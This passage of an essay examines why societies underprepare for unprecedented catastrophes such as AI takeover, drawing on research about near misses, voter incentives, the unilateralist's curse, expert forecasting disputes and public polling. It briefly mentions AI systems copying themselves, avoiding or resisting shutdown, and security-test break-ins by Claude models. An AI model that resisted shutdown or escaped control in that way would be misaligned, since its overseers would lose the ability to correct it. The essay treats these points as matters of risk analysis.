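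Researchers have disagreed about how far small samples alone explain why people underweight rare events when they learn from experience. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error explains only part of it. The cause matters because people can enlarge a small sample by pooling their records, as insurers do, but pooling won't stop them from giving too much weight to recent events.

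Pooling experience also can't help with a disaster that leaves no survivors. After a flood, the people who were hit can warn the people who weren't. If the 1 per cent event were human extinction, everybody still alive after 50 attempts would have seen no disasters, whether the risk had been 1 per cent or 10 per cent.

The students who read the odds made the opposite mistake and chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were. This is another way to reconcile findings that people exaggerate rare risks with findings that they neglect them. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a vaccine after which about one child in 14,000 has seizures. Parents who look up the figure may worry about seizures more than doctors, few of whom have seen a case.

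People know an unprecedented catastrophe only by description, so on this evidence they might worry about it too much. But the students were told the exact odds, and nobody can give exact odds for an AI takeover. People who hear warnings about AI also use it every day without coming to harm, so they learn from both description and experience. The experiment tested the two separately, so it can't show which would have more influence.

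### Why near misses can make people bolder

Near misses, events that could have been disasters but were not, might fill the gap in the record because they are more common than disasters. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent safeguards fail together, and each fails one time in ten. On average, disaster strikes once in 1,000 attempts, but exactly two safeguards fail 27 times in 1,000. Over 50 attempts, there is a 95 per cent chance of no disaster and about a 75 per cent chance of at least one near miss in which only one safeguard held. Somebody who counted the failed safeguards could estimate the danger well before a disaster happened.

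People often treat near misses as successes rather than warnings. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and lower after a failure. In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data on how often equipment failed, but told only one group about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often, because the near misses had made the situation feel safer.

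Avoision's *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2019) quotes a Harvard Business Review article reporting that several near misses preceded every disaster and business crisis the researchers studied, and that managers ignored or misread most of them. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because the researchers started from disasters. They would also need to know how many similar near misses were not followed by a disaster.

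Near misses can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that the effect depends on how people interpret them. Those who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern held for hurricanes, cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling.

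The researchers call the reassuring kind of near miss "resilient" and the alarming kind "vulnerable". The same event can be either. If a chance pattern of trees diverts a mudslide from a house, the owner may conclude that the house is well placed or that it was nearly destroyed. Dillon writes in *Close encounters* that signs of harm make the alarming interpretation more likely, so people learn more from a near miss when someone points out the damage it could have done. Dillon thinks near misses change people's sense of how bad the consequences would be more than their estimate of how likely the disaster is, in which case better statistics alone won't correct the error.

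How people interpret near misses also depends on personality. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a questionnaire, developed with 298 respondents, that measures how inclined a person is to see near misses as alarming or reassuring. The scores helped predict how people responded to an imagined disaster. Dillon notes that researchers still need to find out which interpretation a group, such as a government or a company, adopts when its members disagree.

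Some evidence from real disasters is more encouraging than the experiments. In July 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, whose study Dillon summarises, found that this needless evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year, so they had not learned from one false alarm to ignore the next warning. But South Carolinians knew from past storms what a hurricane could do, and nobody has such experience of an unprecedented danger.

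The risk communication consultant Peter Sandman describes how hospital staff can become overconfident about infection control. When they make small mistakes, usually no one gets ill, so they may learn that small lapses are safe. This overconfidence puts lives at risk when they face a disease such as Ebola, where the same mistakes are much more dangerous.

### Whether voters reward prevention

Even officials who recognise a danger may have little to gain from preventing it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 counties. They looked at changes within each county, so that permanent differences between counties would not distort the result, and allowed for national swings.

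Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Healy and Malhotra estimated that an extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness, including flood protection and earthquake planning, won no detectable votes. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

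They also estimated that a dollar of preparedness spending prevented about $7 of damage in the next election cycle and about $15 in total. The $15 figure comes from a regression, and by the usual statistical standard the total could be anywhere from about $3 to $27. Even the low end of that range would make preparedness a good investment.

Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for the voters' behaviour. The results were similar whether they counted spending from one year before the election or from three, so voters did not seem to care only about recent spending. Large preparedness projects won no more votes than small ones. Relief won votes when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, but not when it paid for shared benefits such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending pays for shared benefits, so the study can't show whether voters would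 reward prevention that paid them personally.

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) challenge the conclusion that voters don't value prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Majorities chose prevention even among Republicans and people with little trust in government. Prevention remained more popular than relief after respondents had considered arguments for both.

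The researchers reminded survey respondents that more spending might mean higher taxes, but respondents did not have to pay for the spending they supported. The researchers therefore also examined votes on ballot measures, and found that measures to prevent disasters were as likely to pass as other measures.

The two studies can both be right, because voters decide directly on prevention in a ballot measure, whereas in a presidential election they may never hear what the government has done to prevent a flood. Healy and Malhotra had no data on media coverage, so they could not test this possibility. Officials may make matters worse by misjudging what the public wants. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention.

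Bechtel and Mannino found that people opposed preparedness spending because they were unaware of its advantages or misunderstood them, not because they lacked personal experience of disasters, according to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021). Asked to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, the median respondent gave 48 per cent to preparedness.

That result is hopeful for unprecedented dangers because it suggests that people will pay to prevent a disaster without first living through one. But the respondents knew that floods, storms and epidemics happen. If a policy prevented an unprecedented catastrophe, voters would see no change, and the policy's opponents could say that the catastrophe would never have happened anyway.

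### The case for learning by mistakes

Prevention has drawbacks, and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought its advocates ignored them. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. Many people took the accident as proof that nuclear power was too dangerous. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, Wildavsky (1979) argued against demanding that a new technology be shown safe before anyone uses it, writing that "without error there is no learning."

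He pointed out that first models are rarely reliable and improve because people find and fix their faults. The steam engine would never have passed a test that allowed no mistakes. A society that permits fewer trials finds fewer errors and so leaves more uncorrected. It also remains exposed to any dangers the new technology would have reduced.

Wildavsky's second argument was that the list of possible evils is endless, and guarding against all of them uses up the resources people would need to recover from one they had not expected. It also favours large organisations that respond in a uniform way, so their mistakes happen everywhere at once. He preferred to rely on resilience, and he thought variety was the best way to get it. For example, a country with many sources of energy can cope if one fails. He even said he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the energy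 industry.

Wildavsky didn't want to rely on resilience alone. He accepted that a society should guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils, and in his later book *Searching for Safety* he agreed that it should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. His disagreement with people who worry about existential catastrophe is therefore partly about which dangers a society should try to prevent.

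For those that do, the variety he argues for can increase the danger. Several energy sources make a country safer because the failure of one leaves the others running. But if any one trial could ruin everybody, each extra trial adds to the risk. Ten independent trials, each with a 2 per cent risk of ruin, carry a combined risk of about 18 per cent. His objection to waiting still applies, since delaying a useful technology means losing lives it would have saved. But a delay, unlike extinction, can be ended once people have learned more.

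In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) accept that people normally solve complex problems by trial and error, and explain why this works badly for some environmental dangers. A trial may cover the whole planet, its effects may be irreversible, and feedback can take too long. Persuasive evidence that the pesticide DDT was harmful took about 25 years to accumulate, and people kept using it during that time.

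They expected to find that the United States had regulated such dangers badly. After studying toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect, they concluded that its regulators had been surprisingly sensible. Regulators had set up protections against the worst outcomes before any occurred, and sometimes assumed the worst when uncertain. They had also tested for harm instead of waiting for it to appear. Such tests, like NASA's rehearsals, let people learn from errors without risking a catastrophe.

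Morone and Woodhouse cite the absence of any catastrophe in the United States as evidence that the approach worked. They acknowledge that the country might just have been lucky, or that some of the harm might not yet have emerged. American reactors had been running for a little over two decades, which is a short record for judging the risk of a rare accident. In India, a leak from a pesticide plant at Bhopal had killed several thousand people in 1984.

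Three Mile Island shows how easily people can see the same near miss in different ways. Morone and Woodhouse report that residents within fifty miles received an average dose of less than 1 per cent of a year's background radiation, which makes the accident seem like a sign of resilience. They also report that it exposed faults in the plant's design, maintenance, operation and management, which makes it seem like a sign of vulnerability.

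### How aviation learns from incidents

Commercial aviation is perhaps the best example of an industry that learns before disasters happen. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) put the risk on US airlines at 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*. Airlines now have so few accidents to learn from that further improvement depends heavily on near misses.

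Many near misses in aviation would stay secret if the crew did not report them. The journalists Houston, McClure and Crowe describe an airliner on its way to San Diego whose captain pulled up sharply to avoid a navy jet, which passed within about 100 feet. The co-pilot reported this to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which receives thousands of such reports.

Several arrangements make this possible. Pilots who report their own mistakes receive some protection from punishment, and ASMS-Pro's *Near-Misses Lessons for Aviation Safety Managers* credits this protection with bringing in incidents that would otherwise go unreported. The reports also go to NASA, which cannot revoke a pilot's licence. Investigators then decide whether a brief oddity points to a larger risk, using rules of thumb that Downer (2017) describes in a review of Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls*. However, Houston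 and colleagues found that the number of reports was growing while NASA had few people to read them.

Leaders can also help. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that Peter Madsen and his colleagues studied NASA projects and found that staff recognised more near misses when leaders put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency and when they stressed the project's importance.

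Even so, airlines learned less from near misses than from crashes. Using data from 1990 to 2007, Madsen and colleagues found that airlines became safer after accidents, whether their own or other airlines', but after near misses only when the danger was obvious. In *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (The Daily Universe, 2016), Madsen said that airlines were watching near misses more closely than any other industry, but might be overlooking ones they considered benign. Airlines paid more attention to risks that had already caused accidents than to risks that might cause them in future.

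So even in aviation, people learned partly from crashes which near misses to take seriously. That was possible because the industry and its investigators survive a crash. When a danger has no precedent, no earlier accident has shown which oddities matter, so every near miss is of the kind that airlines tend to overlook. As Wildavsky put it, "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left." AI companies could copy aviation's confidential reports and protection from punishment without waiting for a disaster, but they would find it harder to copy the investigators' judgement, which came partly from studying crashes.

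## Disagreement about the danger and how urgent people think it is

When no earlier accident has shown which warnings matter, people have to judge a danger by argument, and they reach different conclusions. This disagreement can prevent joint action because people who see little danger won't make sacrifices to avoid it. If any single party can cause the catastrophe, everyone's safety also depends on whichever party worries least. Even people who agree about the danger may fail to act if it doesn't seem urgent, because governments and voters deal first with whatever seems most pressing and can put off everything else indefinitely.

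### The unilateralist's curse

A group whose members all mean well can still be harmed by its most optimistic member, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, several parties all want what is best for everyone, and each can take some step without the others' consent. Each party estimates the step's value, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Even if the step is harmful, a single party that overestimates its value by enough will take it, and this becomes more likely as the number of parties grows.

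Suppose each of *n* AI developers independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, and builds the system if it makes that mistake. The chance that nobody makes it is 0.9ⁿ, so the chance that at least one developer builds the system is

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

If each developer independently judges the danger correctly nine times out of ten, the chance that at least one misjudges it is 41 per cent with five developers and 65 per cent with ten, even though none of them is greedy or reckless.

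The idea comes from auction theory, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's worth. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but hadn't. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

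The curse also works in reverse when a step needs everyone's consent. If five governments must all sign a treaty, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a good treaty harmful, a good treaty fails 41 per cent of the time. Both versions make restraint in AI harder, because one optimistic developer may be enough to build a dangerous system, and an agreement against building it may be blocked by one sceptical government.

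These figures apply only if the parties make mistakes independently. Real developers read the same research, hire from the same universities and run similar safety tests, so they will often be wrong together. Suppose instead that half the time all the developers rely on one shared judgment, which is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and that otherwise they judge independently.

| How the developers judge | At least one of 5 builds | At least one of 10 builds | A majority of 5 approves |
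|---|---|---|---|
| **Always independently** | 41% | 65% | 0.9% |
| **Half the time together** | 25% | 38% | 5% |
| **Always together** | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Correlated errors make it less likely that somebody builds the system, because there are fewer separate chances to go wrong. But they also undermine majority voting, an obvious remedy. A vote among five developers almost never approves the dangerous system if their errors are independent, but it adds no protection if all five trust the same flawed test. A shared blind spot could also raise every developer's chance of error well above 10 per cent, which would make their agreement misleading.

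Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways to avoid the curse. First, the parties can share their evidence and reasoning, though they may still disagree afterwards. Second, each party can become more cautious by asking what the step is probably worth, given that everyone else who could have taken it has declined. In one version of their model, a lone party should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. With two parties, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, for an estimate of about 1, which is the size of a typical error. Third, parties can "comply in action, defy in thought," accepting the group's decision while still thinking it wrong.

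A vote among the parties able to take a step that may be dangerous would overrepresent optimists, because some people who could have acquired that ability chose not to, thinking the step was a bad idea. This seems especially relevant to AI, where a vote among leading companies would leave out anyone who decided that founding such a company was too dangerous.

The main objection to deferring to the group is that mavericks have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most others with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that unilateral action has done more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential to authority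 that the curse helped by offsetting that deference.

An earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas's *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), adds the reply that the many bets individuals made on new knowledge may have been one large bet that science and innovation are good for people, which humanity won. Winning one bet is little evidence that it was wise or that the next will succeed. This matters a great deal for problems that allow no second chance, because humanity survived even the failures in the historical record, such as the rabbits.

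### Disagreement about values and about facts

The parties in this model all want the same thing, but real parties also disagree about how much future generations matter, how bad it would be to delay cures that AI might discover, which country or company should lead, and whose values an AI system should serve. Even a perfectly accurate forecast would not settle these questions by itself.

People with different values can still favor the same policy. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a third of those deaths, so that 20 million more people would die if it arrived a year later, while extinction would kill 8 billion. Someone who counts only people alive today should accept the delay if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points (20 million divided by 8 billion). Someone who gives equal weight to 800 billion future people should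 accept it for a reduction of only about 0.0025 percentage points. The two would disagree about a year's delay that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, but both would accept one that lowers it by a full percentage point.

Disagreement about who should lead is harder to resolve through better forecasting. Even with perfect forecasts, a government might run a large risk to prevent a rival's victory if it thought that victory would be nearly as bad as extinction, as the hostile teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model do.

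In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers whether such conflicts might fade. Assadi asks whether competition will push the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, and thinks strong coordination between states is one way to prevent this. Coordination is easier when people want the same things. Assadi imagines a socialist and a conservative who each distribute political literature for the public's benefit. They won't work together, but much of their disagreement may come from different beliefs about which policies solve social problems. If so, better social science could bring them closer without changing their basic values.

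Assadi adds two ways that values themselves could converge. If objective moral facts exist and people can discover them, future people may come to agree about them much as they agree about physics. Even if no such facts exist, people who reflected carefully on their own values might arrive at roughly the same ones.

Assadi presents all this as possible, and the time scale is long. For a one-shot problem, people would have to agree before the critical attempt. Agreeing on values wouldn't be enough, because the unilateralist's curse arises among parties who share a goal and differ only in their estimates. A good deal therefore depends on how quickly people can resolve disagreements about facts.

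### What discussion does to forecasts

People who have worked on AI for many years disagree widely about how dangerous it is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, which range from zero for Yann LeCun, through about 50 per cent for Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, to almost 100 per cent for Yudkowsky.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether argument can narrow such gaps. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director says that policy debates usually assume these risks are big enough to matter, but that people rarely state the probability they are starting from. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. About half were experts on particular risks, and the rest were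 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They made forecasts alone, argued about them in teams and could then revise them. Months of discussion brought the two groups little closer. At the end, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran a smaller study to look for the reasons, which they report in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. They recruited 11 people who were sceptical of the danger, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about it. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online and by video, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median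 worried participant spent 31. The table gives each group's median answers.

| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start** | 0.10% | 25% |
| **The same, at the end** | 0.12% | 20% |
| **Chance that by 2100 AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains** | 90% | 88% |
| **Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future** | 2450 | 2045 |
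| **Chance that AI does severe harm to humanity in the next 1,000 years** | 30% | 40% |

After two months the gap was still about 20 percentage points, and many of those who had changed their forecasts said the other side's arguments were not the reason. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The groups agreed that very capable AI was coming and might eventually do great harm, which in the last row includes extinction and large falls in population or well-being. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for one to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group observed that the arrival of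 a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones, as the arrival of humans was for large mammals on most continents.

The participants also found few events before 2030 that would settle the matter. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could do such things as copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5 per cent of the gap. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps but said that real demonstrations would change their views. Some demonstrations of roughly this kind have since occurred, including break-ins by Claude models during security tests in 2026, though by the study's estimate no single finding should bring the two sides together.

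One commenter on the study suggested that the concerned group relies on long, complicated arguments because it is predicting a break with the past and has to explain why that will happen, whereas sceptics can point out that nothing like it has ever happened. Another commenter agreed that this was probably the reason, but replied that such arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that can't persuade careful people with good forecasting records probably isn't an exception.

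These forecasts also show when the case for delay depends on values. On the sceptics' final figure, a year's delay could lower the risk by at most 0.12 percentage points, too little to justify the 20 million deaths in the earlier example unless future people count. On the concerned group's figure, a delay that removed only a twentieth of the danger would lower the risk by a full point, which is enough even if future people don't count. These two groups' dispute over delay is therefore mostly about facts, as Assadi suggests disputes may be. But eight weeks of study and argument hardly changed either group's view of the facts. The study can't show how typical this is, because it had only 22 participants and the researchers picked them because they disagreed.

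### Whether track records can settle it

People can also try to resolve a dispute about the future by trusting whoever has predicted best so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* tried this with the 2022 tournament once 38 of its 172 questions had answers.

Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more badly. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7 per cent probability to the results AI systems later achieved on four tests, and experts had given 24.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought only 2.3 per cent likely by then. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, expecting hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was.

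Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and better forecasters were no more or less worried about existential risk than worse ones. So the tournament doesn't yet show whom to believe about extinction. Most of the short-term questions concerned slow trends or rare events that didn't happen, and simply extending the current trend gave more accurate forecasts than the typical participant did. That method can't predict an unprecedented catastrophe, so its success isn't evidence that one is unlikely.

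The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's. This supports Bostrom and colleagues' advice that parties pool their judgments before any of them acts.

### What wider surveys of experts find

The participants in these studies were unusually well informed about AI risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed a more typical group of 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, two thirds of them academics. Of these, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 43 per cent thought such risks were overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Forty-two per cent thought artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about.

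The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool with no goals of its own that people could always turn off. Others expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and they considered safety research more important. AI safety researchers were far less confident than academics that people could simply switch off a misbehaving system. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), the safety researchers averaged 1.3 and the academics 2.9.

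The respondents who worried least also knew least about the arguments. Sixty-three per cent of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the prediction that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation. Field concludes that explaining the basic concepts better would help.

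Learning the concepts might cause concern, but people who are already worried also have more reason to study the subject, so the correlation doesn't show that it does. There were only about ten safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme, and only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study had learned the arguments thoroughly and were still not convinced.

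*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a more recent survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, separates some of the disagreement about danger from disagreement about how fast AI will improve. In May and June 2026, a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public made predictions, including the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. These are the median expert's answers under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030.

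| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress: AI is a capable assistant** | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| **Rapid progress: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks** | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk this century by five, so two experts who agree about everything else can reach different conclusions because they expect different speeds. This disagreement will be partly resolved by 2030. But if progress is rapid, people will find out how fast it is at the same time as they face the danger, and forecasters on both sides said that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

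Experts and superforecasters were much closer on smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70 per cent. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happened, was as likely as not to come by 2035. They disagreed among themselves about what would follow. Some expected disasters on this scale to lead to protective rules before anything much worse could happen, which assumes that people would treat them as warnings.

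Members of the public put the chance of such an event at only 35 per cent. That fits Wiener's expectation that experts would worry more than the public about dangers nobody has experienced.

### Why people may ignore honest warnings

Colo (2022), in *Cassandra's Curse*, explains why experts who see more danger than the public does may fail to create urgency by warning people, even when nobody is irrational. The paper models several parties who each contribute to a shared harm, as countries do when they burn fossil fuels. An expert who cares only about everyone's welfare knows how bad the damage will be, but the parties can't check what the expert tells them. When there are many parties, or the damage is not very severe, the expert's reports carry no information in equilibrium, so the parties ignore them and act on their prior beliefs.

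A public-spirited expert has a reason to exaggerate the danger. Each party counts only the damage to itself, so even a party that knows the truth does more harm than is best for the group. If every party believed the danger was worse than it is, they would all behave better.

Suppose each unit of some activity does the same damage to every party, either 2 if the danger is mild or 10 if it is severe. Each party cuts back in proportion to the damage it expects to suffer itself. With *n* parties, each would act in everyone's interest if it believed its own damage was *n* times the true figure.

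With two parties and a mild danger, the expert would like them to believe that the figure is 4. The true figure, 2, is closer to 4 than 10 is, so the expert does better to tell the truth, and the parties can trust the report. With five parties and the same mild danger, the expert would like them to believe that the figure is 10, and can achieve this by calling the danger severe. The parties know this, so they learn nothing from a warning of severe danger and ignore the expert even when the warning is true. In this example, the expert has a reason to exaggerate a mild danger once there are more than three parties.

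The conditions under which parties ignore warnings in Colo's model may not hold for AI, because there are only a few leading developers and extinction would be as severe as damage can be. The result also depends on nobody being able to verify what the expert reports. If outsiders can repeat a test in which an AI system resists shutdown, they don't have to take anyone's word for it, which may be why the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study asked for demonstrations. However, the model has a single expert who knows the truth, whereas AI experts contradict one another in public, which gives listeners another reason to keep their existing beliefs.

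### How people judge extinction

Even people who accept a warning may not regard extinction as a special kind of disaster. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, with 2,507 participants from Britain and the United States. Most thought it important to prevent human extinction. The researchers then asked people to compare three outcomes, adapted from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone.

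Almost everybody agrees that a catastrophe that kills everyone would be worse than one that kills 80 per cent of people, and worse than no catastrophe. People disagree about whether the first difference, between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, is bigger than the second, between 80 per cent and everyone dying. The first is four times as large if only deaths count, but the second could be far larger if we include the future generations who could descend from the survivors. In one experiment, only about 23 per cent of participants judged the second difference to be bigger.

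The answers changed considerably with how the researchers put the question. Nearly half of people chose the second difference when the catastrophe sterilised people without killing them, or when the species in danger was zebras. About half did so when asked to consider the long-term consequences, and roughly three quarters when told that the survivors would build a much better world. People apparently concentrate on the immediate deaths, and when those are less prominent, more of them notice that extinction also ends everything that would have come later.

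So some of the apparent disagreement about the value of future people may come from differences in what people happen to be thinking about. This is mildly encouraging for Assadi's idea that reflection could bring values together. People also don't need to care about distant generations to find the danger from AI urgent. If they expected a catastrophe within a decade or two, the deaths of everyone now alive would be reason enough.

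People would have to think human extinction likely before they saw it as urgent, and most have no stable opinion about how likely it is. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5 per cent when they gave a percentage, but about one in 15 million when they gave odds of one in some number. Poll results can therefore suggest alarm or complacency depending on the form of the question.

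### What the public wants done about AI

Surveys on the pace of AI give more consistent results, at least in the United States. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 per cent of American adults in February 2026 thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. In a YouGov (2026) survey in early May, 71 per cent said too fast. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of 2,140 adults surveyed that September said too fast and 8 per cent too slowly.

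The concern is common in both parties. In AP-NORC's survey, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. YouGov found a much smaller difference a few months earlier, 71 per cent against 66.

But people can be concerned about a danger without treating it as a priority, and can treat it as a priority without being willing to pay to reduce it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten American adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China, a common argument against slowing down.

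However, people rated protecting workers as highly important about as often as keeping AI under control. Respondents could also call every goal very important, whereas a government with limited time and money has to choose. "Human control" can mean many things, from preventing an AI takeover to keeping a doctor involved in a diagnosis.

Much of the concern is about familiar harms. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry about AI was job losses, including his own. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 29 per cent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24 per cent blackouts and 21 per cent job losses.

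This may also explain why the public wants AI to slow down even though it thinks a major AI disaster is less likely than experts do. People can support restraint for different reasons, and a coalition of worried workers, householders and safety researchers could be larger than any one of those groups. But it might accept measures that do little about the least familiar danger, an AI takeover. Retraining for truck drivers and a cap on electricity prices would satisfy many of its members without making a takeover any less likely.

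There is less evidence about what people would give up to slow AI. They can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without giving anything up, just as respondents in Gilens and colleagues' surveys could support disaster prevention without paying for it. The Politico poll, which put a price on a related choice, found that 37 per cent of people would support a new data centre in their area, but only 23 per cent would if it added $5 a month to their energy bills, and 12 per cent if it added $50. These higher bills would come from building AI, so they are a reason for restraint. But if $5 a month can reduce support this much, support for slowing AI might also shrink once slower development had visible drawbacks, such as delayed medicines or smaller pension funds.

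Politicians have a further reason not to act on the polls. In AP-NORC's survey, 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither. Only 31 per cent approved of how President Trump was handling it. When voters are dissatisfied but see no difference between the parties, neither party can expect to gain much by being more careful than the other.

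An agreement on AI would also need the consent of countries whose people see the technology differently. In an international Ipsos survey cited in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83 per cent of respondents in China thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States, 40 per cent in Canada and 36 per cent in the Netherlands. Ipsos surveyed people online, and its Chinese respondents were more urban and better educated than China's population, so the true difference may be smaller.

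People can like AI products and still want rules for them. A 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that 70 per cent of people thought AI needed regulation. We also can't tell from attitudes to today's products what people think about losing control of much more capable systems. But those attitudes do suggest that a slowdown would feel like a bigger sacrifice to many people in China than to most Americans, so Chinese negotiators might reasonably ask for something in return.

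## How earlier global dangers were handled

Rivals have made agreements of this kind before, over diseases, industrial chemicals and weapons. The table compares six dangers on the questions that matter most for a problem that allows no second chance. Mirror life, in the last row, is hypothetical life built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms.

| Danger | Could people undo a failure? | Did they get feedback? | Did they know the danger point? | Who had to agree? | What did restraint cost? | What happened? |
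|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Smallpox** | Yes, by starting again | Yes, from visible cases | Yes, the goal was zero cases | Every country with the disease, plus donors | Less than it saved | Last natural case in 1977 |
| **Ozone loss** | Yes, over decades | Yes, the ozone hole | No | 24 countries at first, later all | Little, thanks to substitutes | CFCs phased out by 2010 |
| **Climate change** | Only partly | Yes, but slowly | No | All large emitters | A lot, and unevenly | Emissions kept rising |
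| **Nuclear weapons** | Perhaps not, after an all-out war | False alarms and crises | No | Two countries at first, now nine | Giving up arms that rivals might keep | No use in war since 1945 |
| **Biological weapons** | Perhaps not, if a germ spread worldwide | Accidents, some of them hidden | No | Every country with the skills | Little for nuclear powers | A ban that the Soviet Union broke |
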